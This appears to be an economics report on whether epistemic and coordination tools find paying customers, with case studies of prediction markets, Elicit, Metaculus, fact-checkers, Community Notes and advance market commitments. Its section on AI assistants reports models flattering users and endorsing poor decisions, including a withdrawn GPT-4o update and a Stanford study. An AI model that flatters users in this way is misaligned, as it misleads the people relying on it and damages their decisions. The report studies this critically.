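Past-casting and short-range forecasting questions could serve as surrogate endpoints, since a buyer can check them within weeks. A surrogate helps only if it predicts the result that matters. Doctors can check whether early signs in leukaemia predict how long patients survive, but nobody can check whether skill at forecasting next month's elections predicts skill at forecasting a civilization's collapse. Funders can help to some extent. Medical Xpress (2015) quoted Williams as saying that the public sector was more willing than private companies to invest in long projects.

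### Patents, insurers and proof

All three medical studies concern products that companies can charge for. Patents keep rivals from copying a new drug for years, so more patients mean more revenue. A reliability record, however, could gain ten million readers and almost no revenue. The studies are therefore evidence about how companies respond to paying customers, not to greater public need or a larger free audience.

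Patients also seldom pay the whole price of a drug. The spending figures that Acemoglu and Linn used include payments by insurers and public programmes, and Medicare created a market for flu vaccine by paying for people who would otherwise have had to pay something themselves. No insurer pays for citizens to use a fact-checker. Someone could take on that role, but private demand alone wouldn't lead anyone to do so.

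A drug company must prove to regulators that its product works, so paying for vaccines rewards those that prevent disease. Paying for fact-checking tools in the same way might reward the ones that customers find most agreeable. A funder who raised demand without also setting up a trustworthy test could get more tools that are no more accurate.

AI tools have the advantage of being faster to develop than drugs, which typically take 10 to 15 years to get from the laboratory to approval. A small team can now build a working prototype of an AI tool in a day. If customers for epistemic tools appeared, companies would probably respond in months rather than years.

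### Who wants fact-checked news

Whether those customers exist depends partly on how much people value accuracy. Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2021), in *Do people demand fact-checked news?*, offered American Democrats a newsletter about an economic relief plan and varied whether its contents would be fact-checked. When the stories came from a source that shared the readers' politics, fact-checking made little difference to overall demand, even though readers believed it made the newsletter more accurate.

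Fact-checking lowered demand among Democrats with strong ideological views and raised it among moderates, so the two effects partly cancel in the average. In a hypothetical audience that is 40% strongly ideological and 60% moderate, a fall of 5 percentage points in the first group and a rise of 4 in the second would raise total demand by only 0.4 points. A company that looked only at total sign-ups would conclude that users didn't care about fact-checking.

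Chopra, Haaland and Roth found the same pattern in an earlier version with more than 8,000 American respondents, reported in *The Demand for Fact-Checking*. In both versions, fact-checking raised demand among all groups of respondents when the stories came from a source on the other side of politics. People seem to want protection from their opponents' errors more than from their own side's. A company could profit from that demand by checking only one party's claims, but this would do little to help a society agree on facts.

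The experiment measured whether people wanted a newsletter, which is an easier test than asking them to pay for one. Readers also lost little by being wrong about a relief plan, since one person's opinion rarely changes a policy. A bank deciding whether to lend to a company, or a ministry deciding whether to close a border, loses a great deal by relying on a false claim. The results suggest that a consumer fact-checker will struggle, but they are much weaker evidence about demand from institutions.

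### Paying more for safer devices

Consumers do seem willing to pay for security. *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan et al., 2023) studied internet-connected ("Internet of Things") household devices, such as smart speakers, in a two-phase online study with 180 participants. The study was incentive-compatible, meaning that participants did best by answering honestly. This matters because people often claim to value security when they don't have to pay for it. Researchers often create this incentive by letting a participant's answer determine whether they really buy the product, and at what price.

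The researchers varied five security and privacy features, separately and together on a label. Participants would pay a significant premium for better practices. The premium was largest for devices whose cloud storage didn't identify the user and smallest for multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity beyond a password), which participants found inconvenient.

That ranking fits Ross Anderson's remark about computer users who would pay to protect themselves but would pay hardly anything to protect others. Anonymous storage protects the owner's privacy, while a second login step also makes it harder for criminals to take over the device and use it against someone else. There is therefore private demand for secure devices, but it is weakest for some of the protection that would matter most to other people.

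Even existing demand depends on buyers seeing the information. Duke Today's *Smart Devices* (2023) reported Emami-Naeini's concern that companies could opt out of a voluntary label if they thought it would drive customers away. She recommended a mandatory one. A label could solve Akerlof's problem here because an independent tester can check how a device stores data. Such a label would be harder to design for a system that gives advice on foreign policy.

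Together, these two experiments suggest that consumers will pay more readily for products that protect them than for products that might correct them. We can't conclude that people value security more than accuracy, because one experiment measured prices and the other measured interest in a newsletter. The device study, with only 180 participants, is also too small to predict sales.

### Prediction markets inside three companies

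Organizations ought to be more willing than newsletter readers to pay for accuracy, since they lose money when they are wrong. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz 2015) studied prediction markets that gave better forecasts to three large companies, Google, Ford and one that the published paper calls Firm X. An earlier draft (Cowgill and Zitzewitz 2013) identified Firm X as Koch Industries.

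Employees in a corporate prediction market trade contracts on questions such as when a product will launch or how many units will sell. If a contract that pays $1 for a launch by June trades at 60 cents, the price implies about a 60% chance of launch by then. An employee who knows that the project is late can profit by selling. Her sale lowers the price, so the forecast includes information that she might never have mentioned in a meeting.

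Economists had reasons to doubt that prediction markets would work inside a company. Few people trade, the prizes are small, and some traders may want to move the price to make their own project look good. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) had already found problems at Google. Prices were too optimistic, especially on days when the company's shares were rising, and newly hired employees were among the optimists. People who sat within a few feet of each other tended to trade alike. The traders were also not typical of Google's workforce, since engineers and other quantitative employees took part more and did better.

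Despite their biases, the markets forecast better than each of the three companies' own experts, reducing mean squared error by as much as 25%. This measure averages the squared differences between forecasts and results, so large mistakes count heavily. The biases shrank over time as traders gained experience and less skilled ones dropped out.

The economics blog post *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (Marginal Revolution, 2015) welcomed the findings. The economist Robin Hanson, a long-time advocate of such markets, commented that whether they worked depended on what one meant by "worked", because the companies had discontinued them. Another blog, Information Transfer Economics (2015), is the source for this exchange, so it is weak evidence about exactly when or why each company stopped. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* similarly describes the corporate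 track record as mixed, both at Google and at many other companies.

One possible reason is that the gain was worth less than the time employees spent trading. A 25% cut in mean squared error reduces the typical error by only about 13%. Suppose a carmaker sells 10,000 cars a week, and its experts' forecasts are usually off by 1,000 while the market's are off by about 870. If each misjudged car costs $50 in storage or lost sales, the market saves $6,500 a week. But if 200 employees each spend half an hour a week trading and their time costs $100 an hour, the market costs $10,000 a week. With these invented figures, the company would be right to close the market.

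Another explanation is that accurate forecasts can hurt the people who decide whether to keep the tool. A manager who has promised a product by June gains nothing from a public market price that implies a 20% chance of meeting that deadline. The company would benefit from knowing, but the manager may control the tool's budget. The British Post Office had a similar reason to avoid a system that might have exposed its faulty software. Appropriability can be low even within a single organization, because the person who pays for the information isn't the one who gains from it.

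These explanations lead to different predictions for AI forecasters. If the problem was that markets took too much of employees' time, AI should largely solve it, since a program can answer thousands of questions without taking them away from their work. Companies that gave up on markets would then keep AI forecasts. If the problem was unwelcome news, making forecasts easier to produce won't help much, and a government ministry might be even slower to adopt them than a carmaker, because its errors may not show up in any accounts.

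A nervous manager can consult an AI forecaster privately and ignore the answer, whereas a market would show the forecast to everyone. That makes him more likely to buy the AI forecaster, but his colleagues then learn nothing from its forecast.

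## Case histories of epistemic, deliberation and coordination tools looking for customers

Google, Ford and Koch dropped their internal prediction markets even though the markets forecast well. A business that sells a tool to outsiders can respond to weak demand by changing the tool or looking for different buyers. The makers of several products below did so, and most of their changes moved the products toward private benefits that customers would pay for.

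| Product | Who first paid | Who has paid since | How the product suits the payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicit | Donors, through a nonprofit | Venture investors, researchers, drug companies | Reviews medical evidence, though it began as a tool for forecasters |
| Metaculus | Donors, with unpaid forecasters | Donors, and clients that commission forecasts | Tests AI forecasters as well as collecting human forecasts |
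| Kalshi and Polymarket | Venture investors | Traders and larger investors | Offer mostly sport |
| Full Fact | Charitable donors | Donors, technology companies, other fact-checkers | Checked social media posts for Meta and licenses its software |
| Community Notes | Twitter | X, as Twitter is now called | Adds corrections without paid fact-checkers |
| Polis | Its founders' start-up | Donors, and public bodies that run consultations | Free, with results open to everyone |
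| Remesh | Venture investors | Market researchers and employers | Gives one client private results |
| Pactum | Venture investors | Large companies with many suppliers | Negotiates for the buyer |

### Elicit: from forecasters to drug companies

Ought, a nonprofit research organization, built the first version of Elicit for people who make forecasts by judgement. Ought (2020) described a tool that helped them draw probability distributions, track their beliefs over time, work on forecasts together and get alerts when a forecast changed. Ought hoped to automate more of their reasoning later.

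Donors paid for this work. According to Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)*, the grant-maker recommended $1,593,333 for Ought in January 2020, after $1 million in 2019 and $525,000 in 2018. It was mainly interested in Ought's research on factored cognition, the practice of breaking a hard question into smaller ones that are easier to answer and check. Open Philanthropy thought this could help keep advanced AI under control. It was funding the method, which Ought's product was a way to test.

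In September 2023, Elicit left Ought and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally committed to a public purpose. At the time, it raised $9 million from investors and had more than 200,000 monthly users, most of them researchers looking for scientific papers. In February 2025, it raised another $22 million at a valuation of $100 million and had 400,000 monthly users. The two rounds totaled $31 million, ten times the three grants.

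The company then had to find customers who would justify the investment. Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an extract from an update to its investors, describes how it chose them. Elicit's mission is to improve reasoning about high-stakes decisions, but it needed to start with problems that had enough revenue potential. It also wanted those problems to be important, and the first market had to resemble the problems it ultimately cared about. After trying several fields, it settled on health economics, the work drug companies do to estimate whether a medicine is worth its price. By April 2026 it had agreements with about 30% of the twenty largest drug companies.

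Elicit acknowledged that much of health economics is persuasion, since drug companies want to convince the authorities that their medicines are worthwhile. An epistemic tool that only one side can afford may help that side argue better without helping anyone else judge the argument. Elicit suggested helping regulators too, so that both sides would have to reason more carefully. It also conceded that health economics is not the most central field for managing the arrival of advanced AI, though it might help against AI-generated biological threats.

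In a talk published as Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, its chief executive, Andreas Stuhlmüller, described tools he would like to exist. One would label every person on Twitter with how truthful they tend to be, based on several hundred checked claims, which is very nearly the public reliability record from the invented example. Another would answer any question about the future, such as what would happen if California tried to secede, with a set of scenarios and their probabilities. Elicit had a working draft that could attempt the California question, but most of its users were asking about things like the burden of antibiotic-resistant infections.

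Elicit adapted its product to its customers. On its website, it announced a workflow for systematic reviews in February 2025, a search of more than 545,000 clinical trials that July, and support in May 2026 for PRISMA, the standard that medical journals use for reporting such reviews. It also published a test of AI decision-making in the life sciences on which its own agent came first. Elicit knows more about its product's quality than buyers do, like the sellers in Akerlof's used-car market, so buyers will want someone else to repeat that test.

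Individuals still benefit from this arrangement. Elicit's *Pricing* lists unlimited search of more than 138 million papers as free. The plan for systematic reviews costs $468 or $588 a year, depending on the version of the price list, and companies negotiate their own terms. A student in a poor country can therefore use part of a tool that drug companies pay to improve.

Whether commercial work has diverted Elicit from its goals depends on what it does next. Elicit argues that its methods should carry over because estimates of a drug's value, like the decisions it ultimately wants to help with, are hard to verify. Elicit's *How AI will change Pharma R&D*, which draws on more than 500 conversations with drug companies and advisers, gives this some support. A wrong choice of biological target can look right for three to five years, until a trial fails after several hundred million dollars of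 spending. The company also heard that some senior managers love AI but are not great at checking its advice. If Elicit can earn money from buyers like these, its methods might also be useful to a foreign ministry.

But the timetable is tight. In an update, Elicit called 2030 a reasonable middle estimate for when AI will match human researchers at AI research, and acknowledged that customer relationships are hard to speed up. It plans to approach governments earlier than a normal company would, but through autumn 2026 its announcements were still mainly about features for researchers and the life sciences.

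### Metaculus: donors and a few clients

Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' probability estimates for future events into public forecasts, has stayed closer to its original purpose. The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin were among those who founded it in 2015. By September 2022 it had collected more than a million predictions on over 6,000 questions. If each prediction took five minutes, the volunteers had done about 83,000 hours of unpaid work.

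At the same time, Metaculus (2022) announced that it too was becoming a public benefit corporation, because of its work with nonprofits, foundations and public agencies. Drug companies, however, did not become its main supporters. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* describes a grant of $2.75 million to improve the website. Open Philanthropy noted that Metaculus also sells forecasts directly to organizations and runs tournaments on topics they choose.

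Metaculus's partners have included the US public health agency CDC, the charity evaluator GiveWell and the investment firm Bridgewater. The Bridgewater contest was among the tournaments that helped Metaculus reach record numbers of users. An investment firm can use such a contest to look for recruits among the best entrants as well as to get forecasts. A health agency gets only the forecasts, which everyone else can also read if Metaculus publishes them.

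Donors' interest in AI has also changed the product. Open Philanthropy gave $532,400 for tournaments that compared language models with human forecasters, after inviting proposals for tests of AI on consequential tasks. In February 2026, Metaculus introduced FutureEval, a section of the site that ranks models and runs regular tournaments for forecasting programs. This is close to Finnveden's 2024 recommendation of a benchmark that outlasts any particular model. AI companies can use the rankings to improve their products without paying Metaculus, so the case for donor support is stronger here than for most forecasting work.

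Some people who follow the field think forecasting organizations should try to earn money even when donors would support them, because a paying customer is evidence that the forecasts are useful. This argument seems right for a forecast of next quarter's hospital admissions, but less convincing for a forecast of whether an AI system will escape its developer's control in the next ten years. Millions of people could find that second forecast useful without any one of them having a reason to commission it.

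### Kalshi and Polymarket: forecasts that sport pays for

Kalshi and Polymarket are public exchanges for the same kind of $1 contract that employees traded inside Google and Ford. Venture investors funded both at first. Kalshi opened in 2021 as a federally regulated exchange, with contracts on subjects such as inflation and the weather. Polymarket grew on an international platform that wasn't supposed to serve Americans.

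The two exchanges are by far the most commercially successful forecasting products. Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026) gives monthly figures from the data company The Block. The totals below combine the two exchanges.

| Trading volume | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | $0.02bn (2%) | $0.87bn (43%) | $42.0bn (79%) |
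| Politics | $0.73bn (91%) | $0.26bn (13%) | $0.90bn (2%) |
| Cryptocurrency and everything else | $0.06bn (7%) | $0.89bn (44%) | $10.1bn (19%) |
| Total | $0.81bn | $2.0bn | $53.0bn |

Kalshi changed fastest, with sport rising from 4% of its trading in January 2025, when it had just begun to offer sports contracts, to 78% in March. In July 2026 sport again made up 78% of trading on Kalshi, and 82% on Polymarket. The men's football World Cup raised trading volumes that month, but the two exchanges still traded $47 billion in August.

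These sums are much larger than the money people put at risk. ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume* (2026) notes that volume measures potential payouts, not the cash traders paid. Someone who buys 1,000 contracts at 5 cents spends $50 and adds $1,000 to the total. The difference matters most for combinations, bets that pay only if several results come true, because they are cheap and have large payouts. Ramsey and Gouker's *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season* (2026) reports that combinations made up 61% of Kalshi's volume of nearly $5 billion on the opening weekend of the American football season.

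Combinations can also make sport look smaller than it is. ReadWrite's *Kalshi Trading Volume Hits $6B Weekend Record* reported that sport made up 26.2% of the exchange's volume on one Saturday in September, and combinations another 63.6%. Most combinations that weekend were probably bets on football, so sport's true share was probably closer to 90%. Pew observed that sports trading on the exchanges in early 2026 roughly equalled the $40 billion that Americans bet with legal bookmakers, but if The Block counts potential payouts too, the exchanges took in a good deal less than the bookmakers did.

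The way an exchange earns its money makes some subjects more attractive than others. In 2025 Kalshi's standard fee on each contract, before rounding, was

fee = 0.07 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the price in dollars. A contract on an evenly matched game, at 50 cents, brings in 1.75 cents. A contract on a disaster with a 1% chance brings in about 0.07 cents, or one twenty-fifth as much for the same volume. The game also finishes that evening, and the winners can bet again the next day, while the disaster contract ties up their money for a year. An exchange has little reason to promote questions about rare catastrophes even where the law allows them.

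A defender of the exchanges could argue that sports trading pays for their other markets. The same accounts, software and staff serve every kind of contract, and people who join to trade on football may later trade on interest rates. Kalshi's trading outside sport, politics and cryptocurrency grew from $26 million in July 2024 to $2.4 billion in July 2026, though The Block's figures don't separate the subjects within that category. Over the same period, political trading across both exchanges rose 22%, even though July 2024 was in the middle of a presidential campaign. Anyone can read the prices without trading, and since late 2025 Kalshi has had agreements with CNN and CNBC to use its prices in their coverage.

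But political trading fell by two thirds between March and July 2026, from $2.7 billion to $0.9 billion, while sports trading nearly tripled. This could reflect a quiet political summer or traders moving to the World Cup. Dependence on sport also brings a legal risk, because American states regulate gambling and several regard sports contracts as unlicensed betting. ReadWrite reports that Missouri ordered six companies, including both exchanges, to stop offering them without a licence, and that a federal appeals court ruled against Kalshi in a case brought by Californian tribes. CoinMarketCap's *Kalshi Controls 89% of U.S. Prediction Markets as Legal Battles Mount* reports that Kalshi had 89% of the American market, so losing the legal fight over sports contracts could also close the country's main prediction market for other subjects.

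Polymarket found a buyer for its forecasts in October 2025, when the owner of the New York Stock Exchange agreed to invest up to $2 billion in the company and distribute its data to professional investors. Those investors will probably care most about events that move prices, as Hirshleifer's grain trader did.

### Full Fact and Logically: the platforms as customers

Full Fact, a British charity, checks claims by politicians, newspapers and social media users. It also makes software that scans news and transcripts for claims worth checking and matches them with earlier checks. Charitable donors paid for its early work. In 2019, Google's charitable arm gave $2 million to Full Fact and three partners to develop the software, which fact-checkers in about 30 countries have since used.

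Technology companies were also customers. Facebook, now part of Meta, began paying Full Fact in January 2019 to check posts on its network. Full Fact reported earning $171,800 for 96 checks in the first six months, or about $1,800 each. Facebook needed help with viral posts, and its rules exempted politicians' own statements, so the money supported checks of false cancer cures and faked photographs but not of the claims that matter most to a country's decisions.

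Platforms can stop buying whenever their own interests change. In January 2025, Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. That October, Full Fact said Google had ended its funding, which had been worth more than £1 million the year before, including money from funds that Google supported. The platforms had paid partly to satisfy politicians and advertisers who complained about misinformation, but American politicians had begun to complain about fact-checking instead. The cuts were not evidence that the checks had become worse.

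Logically, a British company with venture investors, had customers similar to Full Fact's. It worked for Meta and TikTok and held government contracts to monitor disinformation. After losing both platform contracts, it went into administration, the British insolvency procedure, in July 2025. A new owner bought what remained. Full Fact could ask the public for donations, but Logically's investors had no reason to pay for fact-checks that had no buyer.

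### Community Notes: a tool inside a platform

Meta said it would replace its American fact-checkers with a version of a system that Twitter began testing in 2021. On X, as Twitter is now called, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. The main difficulty is that a large group can vote for whatever suits its politics. Community Notes deals with this by estimating how much of a note's support comes from shared political views. In simplified form, its published algorithm predicts each rating as

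rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, which the software infers from past ratings. *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness after adjusting for these factors. X generally shows a note only if *i*ₙ reaches about 0.4.

Suppose *μ* is 0.2 and raters are equally generous, with viewpoints of +0.7 or −0.7. A partisan note with *i*ₙ = 0.1 and *f*ₙ = 1 gets a rating of 1.0 from its own side and −0.4 from the other. A fair note with *i*ₙ = 0.5 and *f*ₙ = 0.1 gets 0.77 and 0.63. If nine raters in ten share the partisan note's view, it has the higher simple average, 0.86 to 0.76, but the algorithm still rejects it and shows the fair note.

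Nobody buys Community Notes. X pays to run it, and in return gets corrections from volunteers that it would otherwise have to pay for or do without. Since 2025, X has also let outside programmers submit AI-written notes, which human raters then judge. In his talk, Stuhlmüller mentioned the first such note to be accepted and said he hoped automation would bring notes to every post and eventually to other websites.

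Because X publishes the Community Notes algorithm, Meta was able to adopt it for its own notes without paying its inventors. But X can also change the system, so its independence depends on the company's goodwill and could end as quickly as Google's funding of Full Fact did. In February 2025, after notes had contradicted claims he supported, X's owner, Elon Musk, said that governments and traditional media were manipulating Community Notes and that he would fix it.

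### Polis and Remesh: public agreement and private research

Polis began as a start-up in Seattle in the early 2010s. Its founders later released the code for free, and a nonprofit, the Computational Democracy Project, now maintains it. Starting in 2015, Taiwanese civic groups and officials used Polis to discuss questions such as how to regulate Uber. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of the Bowling Green area of Kentucky used it to discuss their county's future and cast more than a million votes on one another's statements. Google's Jigsaw unit supplied AI software to summarize the results.

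Anyone, including an AI company, can run a consultation on Polis without paying its makers. Anthropic used it in 2023 to ask about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. A public body that uses Polis may pay for staff, publicity and advice, but none of that money has to go to the people who maintain the code. Polis is in much the same position as the open-source programs that companies relied on before Heartbleed. Governments can also build their own consultation tools, and some have.

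Remesh, based in New York, sells a similar kind of conversation. A moderator asks a large live audience an open question, and participants type answers and judge a sample of the others. The software then estimates how much of the audience agrees with each answer. Companies use it to test advertisements and product ideas or to ask employees what they think. A soft-drink company, for example, has a reason to pay to learn how a thousand customers feel about a new flavour because it can keep the result to itself.

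Polis and Remesh differ mainly in who chooses the questions and who sees the results. On Polis, participants write the statements that others vote on, and usually everyone can see the results. A Remesh client sets the questions and decides whether to publish the results. Corporate demand could still help public deliberation. In 2020, United Nations mediators used Remesh for dialogues with hundreds of Yemenis and about a thousand Libyans, and revenue from market research had already paid for the software's development. The UN could not have used it this way if Remesh's corporate customers had wanted a very different product.

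### Pactum and the scarcity of coordination tools

AI negotiation has at least one clear commercial success. Pactum, which Estonian founders started in 2019, makes software that negotiates with suppliers by text. Its customers include Walmart and the shipping company Maersk, and it raised $54 million in 2025.

Large retailers have thousands of small suppliers whose contracts no human buyer has time to renegotiate. In Walmart's first trial, in Canada, the software approached 89 suppliers and reached agreement with 64% of them, against a target of 20%. Walmart saved 1.5% on average and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. In return, Walmart could offer suppliers things they valued, such as advance notice before it ended a contract. Both sides could gain from such a trade, so this is a modest example of AI finding deals that people had not made.

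AI tools for negotiating treaties face harder conditions than the software Walmart uses to negotiate with its suppliers. Walmart and its suppliers already trade with each other, courts can enforce their contracts, and neither side fears that the other will use the agreement to destroy it. Walmart also chooses and pays for the software. Rival governments would be unlikely to accept a negotiating tool that worked for one of them, and both would have to trust a neutral tool before either had seen it succeed.

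Neutral AI tools may arrive sooner in arbitration. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone, with a human arbitrator reviewing the decision. Its customers are businesses that want a cheaper ruling, and they rely on the reputation of a roughly century-old organization. A new vendor would find that reputation much harder to acquire than the software. Stuhlmüller's talk also describes Decision Mate, a small project in which an AI system talks to every member of a group at once and looks for a decision they can all accept. Such projects are still far from having a market.

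Hardly any companies sell tools for verifying agreements between rivals. The closest commercial product is confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted in memory while it works and can prove to an outsider which program it is running. Chipmakers and cloud companies sell it mostly to organizations such as banks and hospitals that don't want a cloud company to see their records. The same proof could show a rival that an AI inspector was running only the agreed program, but no one has yet built a business on checking whether two AI developers or two governments are keeping an agreement.

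### Millions of customers for AI assistants

General AI assistants are the strongest evidence against the claim that epistemic tools depend on donors. Millions of people pay about $20 a month for products like ChatGPT and Claude, partly because they want correct answers. In a 2025 study of ChatGPT, OpenAI staff and the Harvard economist David Deming classified about 24% of users' messages as requests for information, up from 14% a year earlier. OpenAI's deep research, which spends up to half an hour searching the web and writes a report with citations, was at first available only to $200-a-month subscribers.

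As a rough calculation, if ten million people pay $240 a year for assistants and a quarter of that payment is for information, they spend $600 million a year on information. That is six times the generous $100 million assumed earlier for all epistemic and coordination tools, and it excludes business customers. Sales of assistants may well have done more for ordinary people's access to accurate information than all the grants in the field.

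Companies can charge for an AI assistant because it answers one person's question at a time, behind a password. This also limits how well it can correct a false rumour that reaches a million people, because each of them has to doubt the rumour and ask about it. Some will, and the assistant will often correct them, but their neighbours will not see the correction. Customers also pay nothing extra for an answer that makes them better voters.

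The harder question is whether customers reward accuracy or agreement. OpenAI faced this conflict in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, made it flatter users and endorse poor decisions. The company withdrew the update within days and explained that it had given weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI had released the update after users in tests seemed to like it, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off.

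Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford reported in 2025 that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right, and less willing to repair the relationship, than those who used a less flattering one. The first group also rated the AI's answers as better and were more likely to want to use it again. An assistant company that optimized for repeat use would therefore be rewarding flattery, even though it made users less willing to repair their relationships.

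However, customers punish some kinds of error. Companies advertise lower rates of invented facts, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. That release also gives mixed evidence about whether customers want flattery. Many users complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o, and OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. But when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT early in 2026, it said only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. By then, at least, the complaints came from a devoted minority, though the newer models had also become warmer.

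Whether accuracy is profitable may depend on how often users discover the truth. Suppose a user's satisfaction falls by one point when an assistant correctly disagrees with her and rises by one when it wrongly agrees. If she later learns the truth, she gives the honest assistant five points or takes five from the flattering one. If *d* is the probability that she learns the truth, honesty scores −1 + 5*d* on average and flattery scores 1 − 5*d*, so honesty scores higher only if *d* is above 20%. A programmer learns within minutes whether the code runs, and a traveller learns within days whether the train exists, but someone who asks whether a foreign government can be trusted may never find out.

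The strengths and weaknesses of current models fit this pattern, although training methods alone could explain them. Elicit observed in an investor update that Anthropic's Claude Mythos invented facts much less often than earlier models but was still weak at judging its own certainty, telling correlation from causation, and predicting which strategies would work where it couldn't easily check. Elicit also noted that organizations prefer to buy things with clear, measurable benefits. Better benchmarks could shift some of the demand. Stuhlmüller proposed testing whether ChatGPT favours OpenAI, how easily users can push a model off a correct answer, and whether events it rates 70% likely happen 70% of the time. He knew of no public dashboard that tracked flattery across all the main models.

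Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* argues that the behaviour of early AI systems will shape what users expect, and so what behaviour there is a market for later. A company might also train a model on something like its own profits without noticing the resulting bias. Forethought gives no measurements of demand, and users who got bad advice might instead become more demanding. The evidence so far suggests that commercial assistants will keep getting more accurate on matters that customers can check, with much weaker pressure for accuracy on the disputed and distant questions that matter most for existential security.

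### Failures that leave no history

The evidence that commercial demand shapes these tools is strongest where the company itself explains its choice. Elicit wrote that it couldn't start with problems that lacked revenue potential, and then picked a field where drug companies pay. Kalshi's figures show the same effect in the three months after it added sport. Logically collapsed as a direct result of losing two customers. In each case, the company gained or lost revenue, and it or its product changed soon afterward.

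It is much harder to say how often epistemic tools drift toward business buyers. Companies with customers issue press releases, and donors list their grants, but a team that builds a fact-checker over a weekend and then goes back to paid work usually leaves only a dead web page. Suppose that 200 teams built epistemic tools, that ten changed course and found customers, that ten kept their purpose with donors' help, and that 180 stopped. An observer who knew only about the twenty survivors would conclude that half of such tools drift toward business buyers, when the true figure would be 5%.

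The reasons for those 180 failures would matter even more than their number, but a web page that no longer loads doesn't reveal them. If the tools were accurate and useful but no one would pay for them, the claim about neglected tools would be stronger than the surviving cases suggest. If they didn't work, or if nobody wanted them even for free, more funding would have saved very few of them.

Following a whole cohort from the start would avoid part of this problem. The nine projects judged at the 2025 hackathon would make a small cohort, and the Future of Life Foundation's fellows a larger one. Forethought says several of the fellowship's 2025 projects are continuing, several with the foundation's support. It would be useful to ask every team, including those that stopped, whether anyone had used their tool or offered to pay for it, and what the buyer had wanted them to change.

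## Advance market commitments

If a tool would work but too few people would pay for it, donors can promise in advance to pay part of the price. An advance market commitment is a binding promise of this kind, made before the product exists, that applies only if the product meets a stated specification. The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed the idea in 2004 for vaccines against diseases such as malaria, which mainly affect people too poor to attract drug companies. Advance market commitments are a form of pull funding, so a company that fails to develop the product gets nothing.

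### How a commitment works

Companies neglect such vaccines partly because of poverty and partly because the price is settled after they have paid for development. Suppose a vaccine costs $500 million to develop and $2 a dose to make, and an aid agency needs 100 million doses and values each at $10. The doses are worth $800 million more than they cost to make, so the vaccine is worth developing. But once the company has spent the $500 million, it gains from selling at any price above $2, and the agency knows it. If they split the difference and agree on $6, the company collects $400 million above its production costs and loses $100 million overall. A company that expects this won't develop the vaccine.

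Economists call this a hold-up problem, and Kremer, Levin and Snyder built a model around it in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (2020). In simplified form, a company develops the product only if

*β* × *S* > *R*

where *S* is the total gain from trade, *β* is the share of it that the company can win in bargaining, and *R* is the cost of development. In the example, *β* is one half, so *S* would have to be more than $1 billion.

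Donors who want to change the company's calculation first write a specification, which might list the disease strains a vaccine must cover. They can then leave the choice of method to the companies, which usually know better than donors whether a project will work.

Donors promise to add a fixed sum to the price of each early dose until a fund runs out. This subsidy covers development costs that companies couldn't otherwise recover, because the buyer would bargain the price down. Companies have to believe the promise, so Kremer and colleagues assume that donors lock the money in an account reserved for the subsidy. If donors could divert the money, companies would have no reason to invest under the basic design.

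In return for the subsidy, the company agrees to keep its price below a cap after the fund runs out. Without a cap, a country might build its vaccination programme around a new product and then face a monopoly price.

An independent body judges whether the product meets the specification, because donors might otherwise be tempted to find fault with a vaccine after the company had paid to develop it. That would be another kind of hold-up.

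The buyer usually has to pay something too. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, describe this copayment as a market test, which is useful because nobody can foresee everything a specification should include years ahead. Their example is a malaria vaccine that meets every requirement but arrives after genetic engineering has wiped out the mosquitoes that carry the disease. No country would pay even a small sum for it, so the donors would owe nothing.

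### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007 for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. The commitment started in 2009 under Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for lower-income countries, and covered 73 countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder view it favourably, but they helped to design it.

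Manufacturers bid for ten-year contracts that capped the price at $3.50 a dose. The target was 200 million doses a year, and each manufacturer's share of the fund matched the share of that target it promised to supply. In 2010, the drug company GSK promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the target, and so earned 15% of the fund, $225 million. Donors paid this as an extra $3.50 on each of roughly the first 64 million of GSK's 300 million doses. GSK received $7 for each of these doses and at most $3.50 for each later one. The subsidy averaged 75 cents a dose over the whole contract. Pfizer signed on the same terms.

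Tying the subsidy to promised supply fixed a weakness in the original idea. If donors only pay a subsidy on each dose, a company with no competitors will eventually collect the whole fund, however small its factory is. A bigger factory would only bring the money in sooner, and if the fund earns interest, the company loses nothing by waiting.

Purchases grew from 7 million doses in 2010 to 161 million in 2019, according to Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report*. Precision Vaccinations (2021) reported another 139 million for 2020, bringing the total to about 1.16 billion. By the end of 2019, 60 of the 73 countries had introduced a pneumococcal vaccine.

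Gavi spent $448 million on these vaccines in 2019. The special fund's subsidy covered $74 million of that, and the rest came from Gavi's general budget. In effect, the donors had added a bonus to the purchases of a large, long-term buyer, which epistemic tools lack.

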